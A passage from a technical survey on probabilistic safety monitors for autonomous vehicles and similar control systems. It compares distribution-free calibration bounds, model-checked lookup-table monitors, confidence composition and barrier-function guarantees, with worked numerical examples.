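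No better method exists. Barber also constructs a procedure whose average width approaches the minimum as the data grow, provided that some learning algorithm estimates q more and more accurately. On the coin-flip track, the best possible procedure is valid but doesn't use the data. It returns the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty set in the other 5%.

Bounds on outcomes have the same problem if they must hold for each observation separately. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. The recorded runs contain any particular image with probability zero, so a method cannot use them to detect a change in what happens after that image alone. It must therefore allow for any outcome after that image. For an unbounded quantity, such as a margin in metres, this gives prediction sets with infinite average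 length.

### What data can establish: averages within bins

The chance of a violation after each single image differs between the coin-flip track and the fixed-fate track, but the average chance over any large group of images is almost exactly the same. A guarantee about such averages can therefore hold on both tracks. Gupta and colleagues prove one for *histogram binning*, which works as follows.

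1. Train a predictor on some of the runs.
2. Divide its range of scores into B bins.
3. On separate calibration runs, compute the fraction s_j that stayed safe among the n_j runs in bin j.
4. For every new observation whose score falls in bin j, output s_j.

Let V_j = s_j(1 − s_j) be the variance of the outcomes in bin j. An *empirical Bernstein bound*, so called because it uses the variance measured in the data, then states that with probability at least 1 − α, all B bins simultaneously satisfy

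|P(S = 1 | bin j) − s_j| ≤ √(2V_j ln(3B/α)/n_j) + 3 ln(3B/α)/n_j.

With 10 bins, 6,000 independent cases in each, and α = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 600, or about 6.40. In the worst case, half of the runs stay safe and the variance is 0.25. The first term is then 0.023 and the second 0.003, so the average safety chance in the bin is within about 0.026 of the observed fraction. If 99% of the runs in a bin stay safe, the variance is 0.0099 and the bound falls to 0.008. With 600 cases in each bin instead of 6,000, the worst-case bound is 0.105.

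The bound holds without a dynamics model or any assumption about the predictor's accuracy. But it requires independent cases, so filling ten bins with 6,000 cases each takes 60,000 separate runs. At five seconds per run, that is about 83 hours of driving, not counting the time to reset the car.

If the engineers want bins of equal size, they have to look at the scores before they draw the boundaries. Gupta and colleagues spend part of the calibration data on this step. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that the split is unnecessary. Once the scores at the boundaries are fixed, the other cases in a bin behave like fresh independent draws from that bin, so the same data can serve both purposes. Their bound for all bins simultaneously is

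ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1))),

where the brackets mean rounding down. It gives 0.022 for the 60,000 runs. The saving is larger in small data sets. With ten bins, the earlier analysis needed about 17,500 cases to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence for a randomly drawn case, and the new one needs 1,500. In a test on credit-card defaults, 500 cases were enough in practice, so the theorem is cautious by a factor of about three.

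More bins allow finer distinctions but leave fewer cases in each. At 90% confidence, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. If clear and foggy moments share a bin, more runs give a more precise estimate of their average chance of a violation but don't show how that chance differs between them.

### Why temperature and Platt scaling have no such guarantee

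Engineers more often correct a neural network's probabilities with a smooth curve. The network turns its raw score z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Temperature scaling* replaces z with z/T, and *Platt scaling* replaces it with az + b. Engineers choose the values of T, or of a and b, that best fit the calibration data.

Both curves rise strictly, so two runs with different scores receive different probabilities. If scores never repeat, each output value is a bin with at most one run, and the argument about the two tracks applies to scores as it did to images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no strictly rising correction can be calibrated for every distribution, even with unlimited data. At 95% confidence, their proof rules out any guaranteed error bound below 0.225.

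These methods can still work well in practice. If the true chance follows an S-shaped curve in the score, Platt scaling will recover it from a modest amount of data. But this is an assumption about the distribution, and it can fail. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) construct a case with only four possible scores in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with infinite data.

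The impossibility result also extends to the expected calibration error. If a training procedure guarantees a low expected calibration error for every distribution, and the outcomes are reasonably noisy, then in most cases its predictors can output no more than about n² distinct values. The scores that engineers report for continuous predictors are therefore estimates that depend on the choice of bins and have no distribution-free bound.

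### Errors that users can measure

Nobody can bound the expected calibration error of a continuous predictor from data alone, so statisticians have looked for measures that are both *testable* and *actionable*. A measure is testable if finite data are enough to estimate it for any distribution, and actionable if a low value protects people who act on the predictions.

*Distance from calibration*, the average change needed to make a predictor perfectly calibrated, is testable but not actionable. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of the car's situations are perfectly safe, and the rest always end in a departure. A monitor outputs a probability of safety of 0.749 in the safe situations and 0.751 in the others. It is within 0.001 of the constant 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated. Yet an alarm that sounds below 0.75 goes off in every safe situation and stays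 silent before every departure.

The team's own proposal, *cutoff calibration error*, is the largest value over all intervals I of

|E[(S − p̂) · 1{p̂ ∈ I}]|,

where 1{p̂ ∈ I} equals 1 if the prediction lies in I and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value. In return, a supervisor who intervenes whenever the prediction falls below a threshold loses at most twice this error compared with the best rule of that kind. For 60,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the estimate is accurate to 0.09, which is poor for so much data, though the constant 20 is probably generous.

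The measure has a more serious weakness for safety, because it weights each range of predictions by how often it occurs. If the low outputs that trigger a monitor's alarm occur in 1% of situations, they can add no more than 0.01 to the error, even if they are completely wrong.

*Cutoff calibration error* compares a supervisor only with others who use a threshold. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that if it is used to cover every possible decision rule, the error of its estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of data points rather than the square root. The paper proposes a new measure that covers every rule without this slowdown, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another that does the same. Neither overcomes the limit in Barber's theorem, because all these measures concern averages over cases with similar predictions.

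Engineers can also define groups in advance, such as fog and clear air, and bin the runs in each group separately. The bound above still applies, with B counting the bins across all groups. Rare groups have few runs, so their bounds are wide. For the 22 pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk in the test by Herd and colleagues, Hoeffding's inequality gives ±0.29, even if they are the only group and share one bin.

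*Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum number of samples that any learning method needs to achieve it. The number of groups used in the proof grows only as a power of the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so the difficulty does not depend on having a huge number of groups. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes similar compromises for prediction sets, where researchers aim for approximate rather than exact coverage for each observation.

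### Observations that repeat

Barber's theorem assumes that observations never repeat exactly, but a digital camera can produce only finitely many images. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, examine how much this matters. Let M be the number of distinct observations that account for most of the probability. Up to a constant factor, the smallest achievable width is

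M^(1/4) / n^(1/2),

until this reaches 1. Intervals can therefore become narrow if M is well below n², and otherwise they cannot.

With 10,000 runs, the expression is 0.1 for M = 10,000, 0.32 for M = 1 million and 1 for M = 100 million. The result for M = 1 million is surprising, because at least 99% of the million observations never appear in the data. But about 50 pairs of runs will share an observation. That is plenty to tell the tracks apart, since the outcomes in a pair always agree on the fixed-fate track but agree only half of the time on the coin-flip track.

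A camera with 1,000 pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce more than 10^2,400 different images. Most are noise that no car's camera will ever record, but the realistic ones still vastly outnumber the square of any feasible number of runs, so for practical purposes camera images never repeat.

Lee and Barber also show that the limit stays the same even if the engineers know exactly how often each observation occurs. The difficulty is entirely in estimating what follows each observation. A perfect generator of realistic camera images would therefore not narrow the intervals unless it also carried information about outcomes.

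Engineers can make observations repeat by discarding detail. Suppose they replace each image with one of 20 track segments, one of five speed bands and a label for fog or clear air. That leaves 200 combinations, and 60,000 runs provide 300 for each on average. The engineers can then bound the chance of a violation for each combination, averaged over all the images that share it. If those images differ in an important respect, such as a puddle on the inside of the bend, the bound on the average remains correct, but the supervisor uses the same bound whether or not the puddle is there.

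### Assuming that similar observations have similar chances

On the fixed-fate track, two images that differ in one pixel can have opposite outcomes. An engineer can rule this out by assuming that the chance of safety changes gradually between similar images. Barber's theorem then no longer applies, and the assumption doesn't require a model of the dynamics.

Suppose the predictor receives only the car's speed at the start of a bend, and the engineer assumes that the safety chance changes by at most 0.01 for each km/h. Runs within 2 km/h of the present speed then have chances within 0.02 of the present one. If 6,000 recorded runs fall in that range, Hoeffding's inequality puts their average chance within 0.018 of the fraction that were safe. The chance at exactly the present speed is therefore within 0.038 of that fraction, with 95% confidence. Data alone cannot provide a pointwise guarantee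 like this one, which also relies on the engineer's assumption.

Estimating the chance of a violation from recorded data gets much harder with more inputs. Barber cites the standard result that averaging over nearby observations gives an error that shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)) if the chance changes gradually, where n is the number of runs and d is the number of inputs. With two inputs, such as speed and position, 10,000 runs reduce this factor to 0.1. With 1,000 pixels, the same number of runs reduces it only to 0.99, and reaching 0.1 would take 10^1,002 runs. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and in favourable cases the error can depend on that smaller number instead of d. This is one reason engineers compress images before making estimates from them.

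The assumption is also harder to justify for images than for speed. A distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels, so two images can be nearly identical by any simple measure of distance and have very different chances of safety. The engineer also has to supply the limit on the rate of change. Lee and Barber note that when the function's smoothness is unknown, no method can determine it from the data and adjust the width of its intervals to match.

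### A model as a restriction on what is possible

Every combination of how often images occur and what follows them is a probability distribution, and a distribution-free guarantee has to hold for all such distributions, including the fixed-fate track. Any assumption reduces the set of distributions the guarantee has to cover. For example, assuming smoothness excludes distributions with abrupt changes, and assuming a dynamics model excludes those that conflict with its equations.

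Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate the effect with linear regression. Suppose the car's margin is a linear function of a few measured quantities, plus random noise from a bell curve of constant width. The standard 95% prediction interval then contains the next margin with exactly 95% probability at every observation, including ones never recorded before. Every run helps determine the same few coefficients, which apply everywhere.

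A dynamics model has the same effect through physics. In a simple model of a car in a bend, the tyres grip as long as v²/(gR) stays below the grip coefficient, where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and R the radius of the bend. If the car takes a 50-metre bend at 20 metres per second without sliding, the grip coefficient must be at least 0.82. The model then implies that the car can also take a 30-metre bend at 15.5 metres per second, even if it has never driven one. Without the model, the run on the wide bend would provide no information about the tight one.

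If the engineers know f, o, the controller, the noise and the distribution of starting states, only one distribution remains possible, and they can in principle compute q(y) without recording any runs. Knowing f alone may not be enough. Suppose the outcome depends only on the car's present state, and half of all states lead to a departure. If o is unknown, the images might carry no information about the state, as on the coin-flip track, or identify it exactly, as on the fixed-fate track. Both possibilities are compatible with f, so the intervals have to stay wide. A camera-based predictor therefore also needs some restriction on how images relate to states.

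Binned guarantees require only independent runs from the conditions of use, so the claim that guarantees require a model is too strong. The claim is roughly right for informative pointwise guarantees when observations never repeat, because these require a further assumption. A dynamics model is one way to supply it, but for a system with a few measured inputs, assuming smoothness may be enough.

The recorded runs cannot fully justify the restriction either. They can refute a particular model, for example if the car slides at a speed that the grip equation allows. But engineers cannot use them to tell the coin-flip track from the fixed-fate track, so they also cannot use them to confirm that the chance of a violation changes gradually. Their reasons for believing this have to come from outside the data set, such as from mechanics or separate tyre tests.

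## What does a known model of the dynamics provide?

Computing the probability of staying safe from exact models takes too much computation for most real systems, and engineers rarely have an exact model of a camera. They can instead simplify the model so that the computed probability is never higher than the true one, and do the slow calculations before the system goes into use. Cleaveland and colleagues designed their conservative monitor this way.

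### A table of worst cases

The engineers first divide the state space into boxes of equal size. For the racing car, one box might hold all states in which the car is 2 to 3 metres from the edge of the track and moving at 18 to 20 metres per second. They then use the dynamics model to work out where the car can go from each box, and add a transition from one box to another if at least one state in the first leads to a state in the second. The simplified model, or *abstraction*, contains every movement that the car can make and some that it can't.

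The camera has no such equations, so the team simulates the whole system, records the errors in the estimated state, and uses their frequencies as probabilities. For example, the estimated speed might be 2 to 3 metres per second too high one time in seven.

The combined model gives a probability for each perception error, but it only lists the boxes the car might enter next, because that depends on where in its present box the car is. *Probabilistic model checking* is a family of algorithms that compute the chance that such a model meets a requirement. Here the algorithm settles every open choice in the way that is worst for safety, and it works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let g_t(b) be the lowest chance of staying safe for t more steps from box b. It is 0 for every box that contains an unsafe state. For all other boxes, g_0(b) = 1 and

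g_t(b) = min Σ_{b'} P(b' | b) · g_{t−1}(b'),

where the minimum runs over the open choices.

Suppose a perception error occurs with probability 0.1 and sends the car into a box from which its chance of staying safe is 0.5. Without an error, the car enters one of two boxes, where its chances are 0.99 and 0.9. The algorithm uses the lower value, so the result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. It uses the lowest value at every step, even if no single starting point could lead to that whole sequence of boxes. Smaller boxes reduce this pessimism, but the algorithm then has more of them to check.

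The team runs this calculation for every box b and every present action u, and stores the results in a lookup table G(b, u).

### Averaging over the estimated state

While the system runs, a state estimator turns the sensor readings into a probability π(b) for each box. The monitor multiplies each probability by the table entry and adds up the products:

p̂ = Σ_b π(b) · G(b, u).

For example, the table gives 0.99 for a box covering speeds from 18 to 20 metres per second, and 0.60 for an otherwise identical box covering 20 to 22. If the estimator assigns these boxes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the monitor outputs 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.873. A simpler version of the monitor uses only the mean of the estimate, here about 19.6 metres per second. That speed lies in the slower box, so this version outputs 0.99 and ignores the 30% chance that the car is in the faster box.

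Using a single distribution π is a simplification. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) show that when a model contains open choices as well as probabilities, the same observations can be compatible with many distributions over states. In their worst case, a model with 2n + 1 states requires 2^n distributions, which is more than a billion for 61 states. Their faster alternative applies model checking to the observations received so far, but must run while the system operates. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid both problems by settling the open choices in the table beforehand, but they must assume that the estimator's single distribution is right.

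### The theorem and where its assumptions enter

By the theorem, the monitor is conservative, meaning that P(S = 1 | p̂ = p) ≥ p for every output p.

1. Split the chance by the true state s: P(S = 1 | p̂ = p) = Σ_s P(S = 1 | s, p̂ = p) · P(s | p̂ = p).
2. Assume that once the true state is given, the monitor's output carries no further information about safety. The first factor then becomes P(S = 1 | s).
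3. Assume that the state estimator is calibrated, and replace the second factor with the estimator's own probability π(s).
4. Assume that the abstraction is conservative, so that P(S = 1 | s) is at least the table entry for the box containing s. The sum is then at least Σ_s π(s) · G(s, u), which is p.

The third step needs a stronger condition than the paper's definition of calibration. The definition applies to each state separately. For example, when the estimator gives a state probability 0.4, the system is in that state 40% of the time. But the proof conditions on the monitor's output, which depends on all the probabilities together. The following example satisfies the definition but contradicts the theorem. Fog and clear air are equally common, and the table entries, shown in brackets, are exactly right.

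| | Box A (1.0) | Box B (0.0) | Box C (1.0) | Box D (0.5) | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, estimated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fog, true | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Clear air, estimated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clear air, true | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The estimator always gives box A a probability of 0.4, and the car is in box A 40% of the time, averaged over fog and clear air. The same holds for box B, and the values for C and D are correct. Yet when the monitor outputs 0.6, the car stays safe only 40% of the time. The proof works if the definition covers the whole distribution, meaning that whenever the estimator outputs a particular π, the true states occur with the frequencies given by π.

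An exact Bayesian filter, which updates π by Bayes' rule, meets this stronger condition, but it needs a correct model of the sensors as well as of the dynamics. If π is the true distribution of states given the observations y, the proof also holds with y in place of p̂ = p, provided that past observations add no information about safety once the true state is known. This guarantees q(y) ≥ p̂(y) pointwise. Recorded runs alone cannot provide a useful guarantee of this kind when observations never repeat.

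The independence assumption in the second step is also doubtful, because the controller acts on the same state estimate as the monitor. Suppose the car is moving fast but the estimator assigns most of the probability to low speeds. The monitor outputs a high chance of safety, and the controller brakes too little. Then, among runs with the same true state, those with higher monitor outputs are less likely to stay safe.

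### The water-tank test

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated water tanks, each holding 100 units and losing 4.3 per time step. A controller can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. The level sensors are noisy and occasionally report an empty or full tank regardless of the true level. The system is safe if neither tank runs empty or overflows during the next ten steps.

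With 101 water levels per tank and five combinations of control commands, the model has 101 × 101 × 5 = 51,005 initial states. Checking all of them took about 24 hours with 50 copies of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, running in parallel. The team then simulated 500 trials of 50 steps, of which 74 ended in failure. They compared the monitor with the version that uses only the mean estimate, and with one that receives the true state, which no real monitor could have:

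| Input to the table | Expected calibration error | Part due to overconfidence | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the estimate | 0.0157 | 0.00818 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Whole distribution | 0.00252 | 0.000899 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.00459 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment receives a higher output than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is the more informative column here because the 74 failures make at most 740 of the 25,000 time steps (about 3%) unsafe. A monitor that always output 0.97 would therefore have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.029, but its area under the curve would be 0.5.

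Using the whole distribution separates safe from unsafe moments almost as well as knowing the true state. The team suspects that the distribution contains information about how well the estimator will perform in the near future. If so, the monitor's output helps predict safety even when the true state is known, which contradicts the independence assumption in the proof.

The test supports the other two assumptions for this system. The state estimator's calibration error was 0.00656. The team could not check the abstraction at every state because there are infinitely many, but the monitor given the true state was slightly underconfident in every bin with at least 50 samples, as expected if the table is conservative.

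Cleaveland and colleagues did not prove that their model is conservative. The boxes over-approximate the dynamics by construction, but the perception error probabilities come from simulations and describe average behaviour. They acknowledge that it is often unclear whether raising or lowering these probabilities would make the model more cautious. A detector that misses obstacles more often is usually more dangerous, but one that overestimates a water level could make the system safer or less safe, depending on how full the tank is.

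### Perception models with a margin of error

Two years later, members of the same team replaced the single estimate of each perception probability with an interval meant to contain the true value. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, apply this to a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and measure how often the network detects it in each bin. They then compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, for each bin. They divide the permitted failure probability among the bins so that the overall confidence level applies to all the intervals at once. The model checker considers every value within the intervals, so users don't need to know in advance whether higher or lower detection probabilities are more dangerous.

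These intervals cover only the average detection rate in a bin, but the rate varies within the bin. The team therefore fits a logistic regression to all the data and extends each interval on both sides by the amount the fitted curve changes across the bin. In their synthetic test, the detection probability at distance x is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). It falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so a bin covering that range adds 0.24 to each side. A bin from 34 to 36 metres adds only 0.05, but it contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider.

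In CARLA, the team collected 181,000 images from 500 drives at a constant speed. In another 500 runs, the car approached an obstacle from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The computed range for the crash probability contained this whole interval for every bin width tested. An earlier method without confidence intervals missed the true value every time.

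The theorem still assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Clopper–Pearson intervals also require independent observations, and consecutive images from one drive are far from independent. For the same reason, a network that misses an obstacle at 40 metres will probably miss it at 39 metres too, but a model whose detection probability depends only on distance treats the two attempts as independent. The CARLA result is encouraging for this car, but the proof doesn't cover streaks of missed detections.

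### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use a model to prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, and then estimate the probability that those assumptions hold.

Their proof relies on *reachability analysis*, which computes a set containing every state that the system can reach under its neural-network controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe whenever the assumptions about the starting state, the dynamics and the sensor errors are true. The engineers split these assumptions into parts that they can monitor separately, such as A₁, "the vehicle started in the verified region", and A₂, "the vehicle moves as the equations predict". Each part has a monitor, M₁ or M₂, that outputs a probability, and a composition function combines these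 probabilities into a single confidence M.

The bound on safety follows in one line. Let A be the event that all the assumptions hold, and suppose that M never exceeds the true chance of A by more than e. Since A guarantees safety,

P(S = 1 | M = x) ≥ P(A | M = x) ≥ x − e.

If the composed confidence is 0.9 and e is 0.05, the chance of staying safe is at least 0.85. This bound holds even if the system can stay safe when an assumption is violated, but the monitor may then be far too pessimistic, because the system can stay safe for reasons the proof does not cover.

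Another theorem bounds the error in both directions. Let e₁ be the largest chance of safety for behaviour outside the model, e₂ the largest chance of safety for behaviour that the model includes but the assumptions exclude, and e₃ the expected calibration error of M as an estimate of A. The expected calibration error of M as a safety probability is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first two terms are small only if violating the assumptions usually leads to failure.

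The remaining difficulty is to obtain a composed confidence with a small error. The simplest method multiplies the two outputs. If M₁ and M₂ have calibration errors of at most e₁ and e₂ (now for the individual monitors), a product of x guarantees

P(A₁ and A₂ | M₁M₂ = x) ≥ (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

when x is larger than both errors. The reason is that neither output can be below x if their product is x. The theorem also assumes that A₁ and A₂ are independent given the product, and that the product reveals nothing about an assumption beyond what its own monitor does. Even with perfect monitors, the guarantee is only x², so an output of 0.5 guarantees a chance of 0.25. Squaring the product removes this gap. An output of x then means that the original product was √x, and the guarantee becomes (√x)², or x.

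Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the *mountain car* problem, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill, within 110 steps. The data came from 2,002 runs, some of them with a steeper hill than the model allows. In the other problem, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of its 194 runs, on average, a fin jams and limits how sharply the vehicle can turn. The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety itself:

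| Monitor | Mountain car: calibration error | Largest overconfidence | Area under the curve | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Largest overconfidence | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| M₂ alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
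| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |

A negative value means that the monitor was underconfident in every bin. Logistic regression learns how to combine the two monitors from their recorded outputs, with no proven error bound. Combining the monitors helps. Violated assumptions were a good sign of danger, since the mountain car succeeded in only 18% of such cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%.

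The guarantee is weak at these error levels. For the mountain car, the individual monitors had measured maximum calibration errors of 0.157 and 0.322. If these are the true errors, a product of 0.9 guarantees only a 0.743 × 0.578 = 43% chance that both assumptions hold. The errors are measurements rather than guaranteed bounds, because the team calibrates the monitors with Platt scaling, which has no distribution-free bound. Squaring the product did not make the mountain-car monitor conservative, because M₂ was overconfident at its highest outputs.

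### What a model adds to the recorded runs

The water-tank trials all began with levels between 40 and 60, but the table covers every level from 0 to 100. An engineer can therefore look up the chance of staying safe from a state that no run has visited. The dynamics justify this extrapolation, but the perception errors do not, because the team pooled them over the states that its simulations reached.

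A model also covers worst cases. A hundred safe runs from one box don't show that every state in the box is safe, but if the abstraction is conservative, the box's table entry is a lower bound on the safety probability of every state in it. The calculation also includes rare but feasible combinations of events, even if no recording contains them.

If the engineers change the controller, they can recompute the table without recording new runs, provided that their perception model still applies. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, explain that it does when the new controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not what the perception network is likely to output in a given state. Suppose a network detects an obstacle 60% of the time at 40 metres and 95% of the time at 15 metres. If a car spends equal time at both distances,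 the overall detection rate is 77.5%. A more cautious controller that keeps the car at 40 metres for 80% of the time lowers the overall rate to 67%, although the rate at each distance stays the same. A conformal bound calibrated on the old runs would no longer be guaranteed to hold, because the new runs are not exchangeable with them.

Scarbro and Mangal use this to build a *shield*, a program that blocks dangerous actions. They assume exact dynamics and compute confidence intervals for the perception rates in each state. The shield then tracks every distribution over states that is consistent with these intervals and the observations so far. It permits an action only if, under every one of these distributions, the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability.

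Some evidence suggests that the structure of a model also makes better use of data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) learns intervals for the transition probabilities of a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows. With the same number of samples, it missed fewer dangerous situations than a regression and was more accurate than a conformal method. However, the comparison favours the model, because the test systems were themselves Markov models, the learner was given the existing states and transitions, and the conformal method was designed for systems without randomness in their dynamics. When the team hid some state variables from the learner in a simple board game, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk.

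### What the model costs

Each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of boxes. A third water tank would multiply the 51,005 initial states by at least 101. At the same rate, 24 hours of checking would become more than three months, and each check would also take longer. Skurka and colleagues' largest test system, a model of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, had 21,520 states, and its analysis did not finish within 12 hours. Scarbro and Mangal's shield with a proven guarantee does not scale to their largest models. Their faster version samples distributions instead of covering them all and lacks the guarantee.

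Some methods do not use boxes. In *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, Feng, An and Xu (2025) search for a function of time and state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value never rises as the system moves. Its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of ever becoming unsafe. They adapt this idea to get an upper bound p on the probability that the system produces the observations seen so far and later becomes unsafe, and a lower bound q on the probability of the observations alone. The probability of staying safe given the observations is then at least 1 − p/q, which is 0.96 when p = 0.002 and q = 0.05. Longer sequences of observations are less likely, so q shrinks as observations accumulate, and even a small error in p can make the bound useless. The method requires the exact dynamics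 and noise distribution, and each observation must place the state within a known region, which a raw camera image does not do.

Cameras are an obstacle for all of these methods. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) says that applying reachability analysis directly to neural perception is infeasible, because models of perception are imperfect or intractable. The usual remedy is to bound the perception error statistically, for example by conformal prediction, and to use the dynamics model for everything else. The resulting guarantee is partly model-based and partly distribution-free, so it depends on the assumptions of both approaches.

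If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, and the error can affect many situations at once. Suppose engineers build the racing car's table with a grip coefficient of 0.82, and rain lowers the actual coefficient to 0.6. The highest speed at which the car can take a bend of 50-metre radius falls from 20 to about 17 metres per second, but the table still lists the speeds in between as safe for every such bend. A perfectly calibrated state estimator would not help. A monitor that checks whether the tyres grip as the model predicts might detect the change, but engineers would have to calibrate the monitor itself on recorded runs.

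## How much of the dynamics has to be known?

The water-tank monitor needed a model of how the levels change and how often the sensors err. Engineers usually know some parts of a system much better than others. They can write down how a car moves, but not how a camera turns a wet road into pixels or how often a gust of wind hits the car. Several recent methods use equations for the known part and samples for the rest. The resulting guarantee can apply to a particular state if the unknown quantity behaves the same way in every state, because a sample from one state is then evidence about the others. Otherwise, the guarantee holds only on average over states.

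### Known motion, unknown camera

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume known dynamics f but an unknown observation model. For each simulated system, they collect 20,000 camera images, label them with the state, and train a neural network g(x, z) to generate an image from a state x and a short list of numbers z, which represents lighting, road texture and anything else that changes the picture. Their central assumption is that for every state and environment, some z gives an image within ε of the real one.

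The team can then compute where the car might go from a known starting state:

1. Take all images within ε of anything the generator can produce for that state.
2. Use a verification program for neural networks to bound the commands that the controller could give in response.
3. Apply f to this range of commands, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
4. Repeat for all states in that set, up to the horizon K.

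If every state in these sets is on the track, the car stays on the track from that start in any light, so its probability of staying safe is 1. If a set touches the edge, the method gives no probability, because the sets are larger than necessary and the car may still be safe.

This is a guarantee about a given starting state. It becomes an average because nobody can check infinitely many starts. The team draws N starts at random and verifies a fraction v of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β, the fraction of all starts that are safe is at least

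v − √(ln(2/β) / (2N)).

With their 2,000 starts and β = 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.03, so the bound can't exceed 0.97 even if every start passes.

Engineers could get a bound of the same form without knowing f or g, by driving 2,000 runs and counting the departures. But that bound averages over both weather and starts. If the car that fails only in fog does so from the same 20% of starts, and fog and clear air are equally common, counting runs gives about 0.9. The reachability bound would be 0.8 at best, but it holds in any weather, even if the light changes at every step.

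The weak point is the assumption about the generator. Ma and colleagues tested it by searching for the z that best reproduced each test image. The average error fell as they made the list z longer, but the proof requires a bound on the worst error, which can't be derived from an average over test images. If the generator can't match low sun on wet asphalt, the computed sets may not include what the car does in those conditions. The images were also tiny, at 8 × 16 grey pixels for the cars and the taxiing aircraft and 64 × 64 for a drone.

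A second loss occurs once the car is moving. The controller receives only images, so even with a complete list of verified states, a supervisor would need a state estimator to determine whether the car is in one of them. The estimator would have the same calibration problems as the water-tank monitor.

### Known motion, unknown disturbances

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, leave out something else. Their system moves by

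x_{i+1} = f(x_i, d_i),

where d_i is a random disturbance, such as a gust. They know f and the state, but have only a sample of M disturbances instead of the distribution. They assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution.

Their main tool is a *barrier function*, a function B of the state that is zero or negative everywhere outside the safe set. The engineers look for a B that also satisfies

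B(f(x, d)) ≥ γ B(x) for every safe state x and every disturbance d,

with γ between 0 and 1. If B is positive now, it is then positive at the next step as well, and at every step after that. The system can't have left the safe set, because B is not positive outside it. The engineers have proved this without simulating a single run.

For example, suppose a car's offset x from the centre of its lane must stay between −1 and 1. Its controller halves the offset at each step and a gust adds d, so the next offset is 0.5x + d. With B(x) = 1 − x² and γ = 0.5, the condition holds for all gusts between −0.5 and 0.5. If one gust in 200 is stronger than that, the car stays in its lane for the next step with probability at least 0.995, from any offset where B is positive. Because the gusts are independent, the probability over k steps is at least 0.995^k.

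When the distribution is unknown, the team searches for a B that satisfies the condition for all M sampled disturbances. A new disturbance may still break it. The guarantee is therefore *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to ε, the chance that a new disturbance breaks the condition, and "probably" to the confidence 1 − β that the sample was not misleading. If B is a polynomial with c adjustable coefficients, a sufficient number of samples is

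M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + c).

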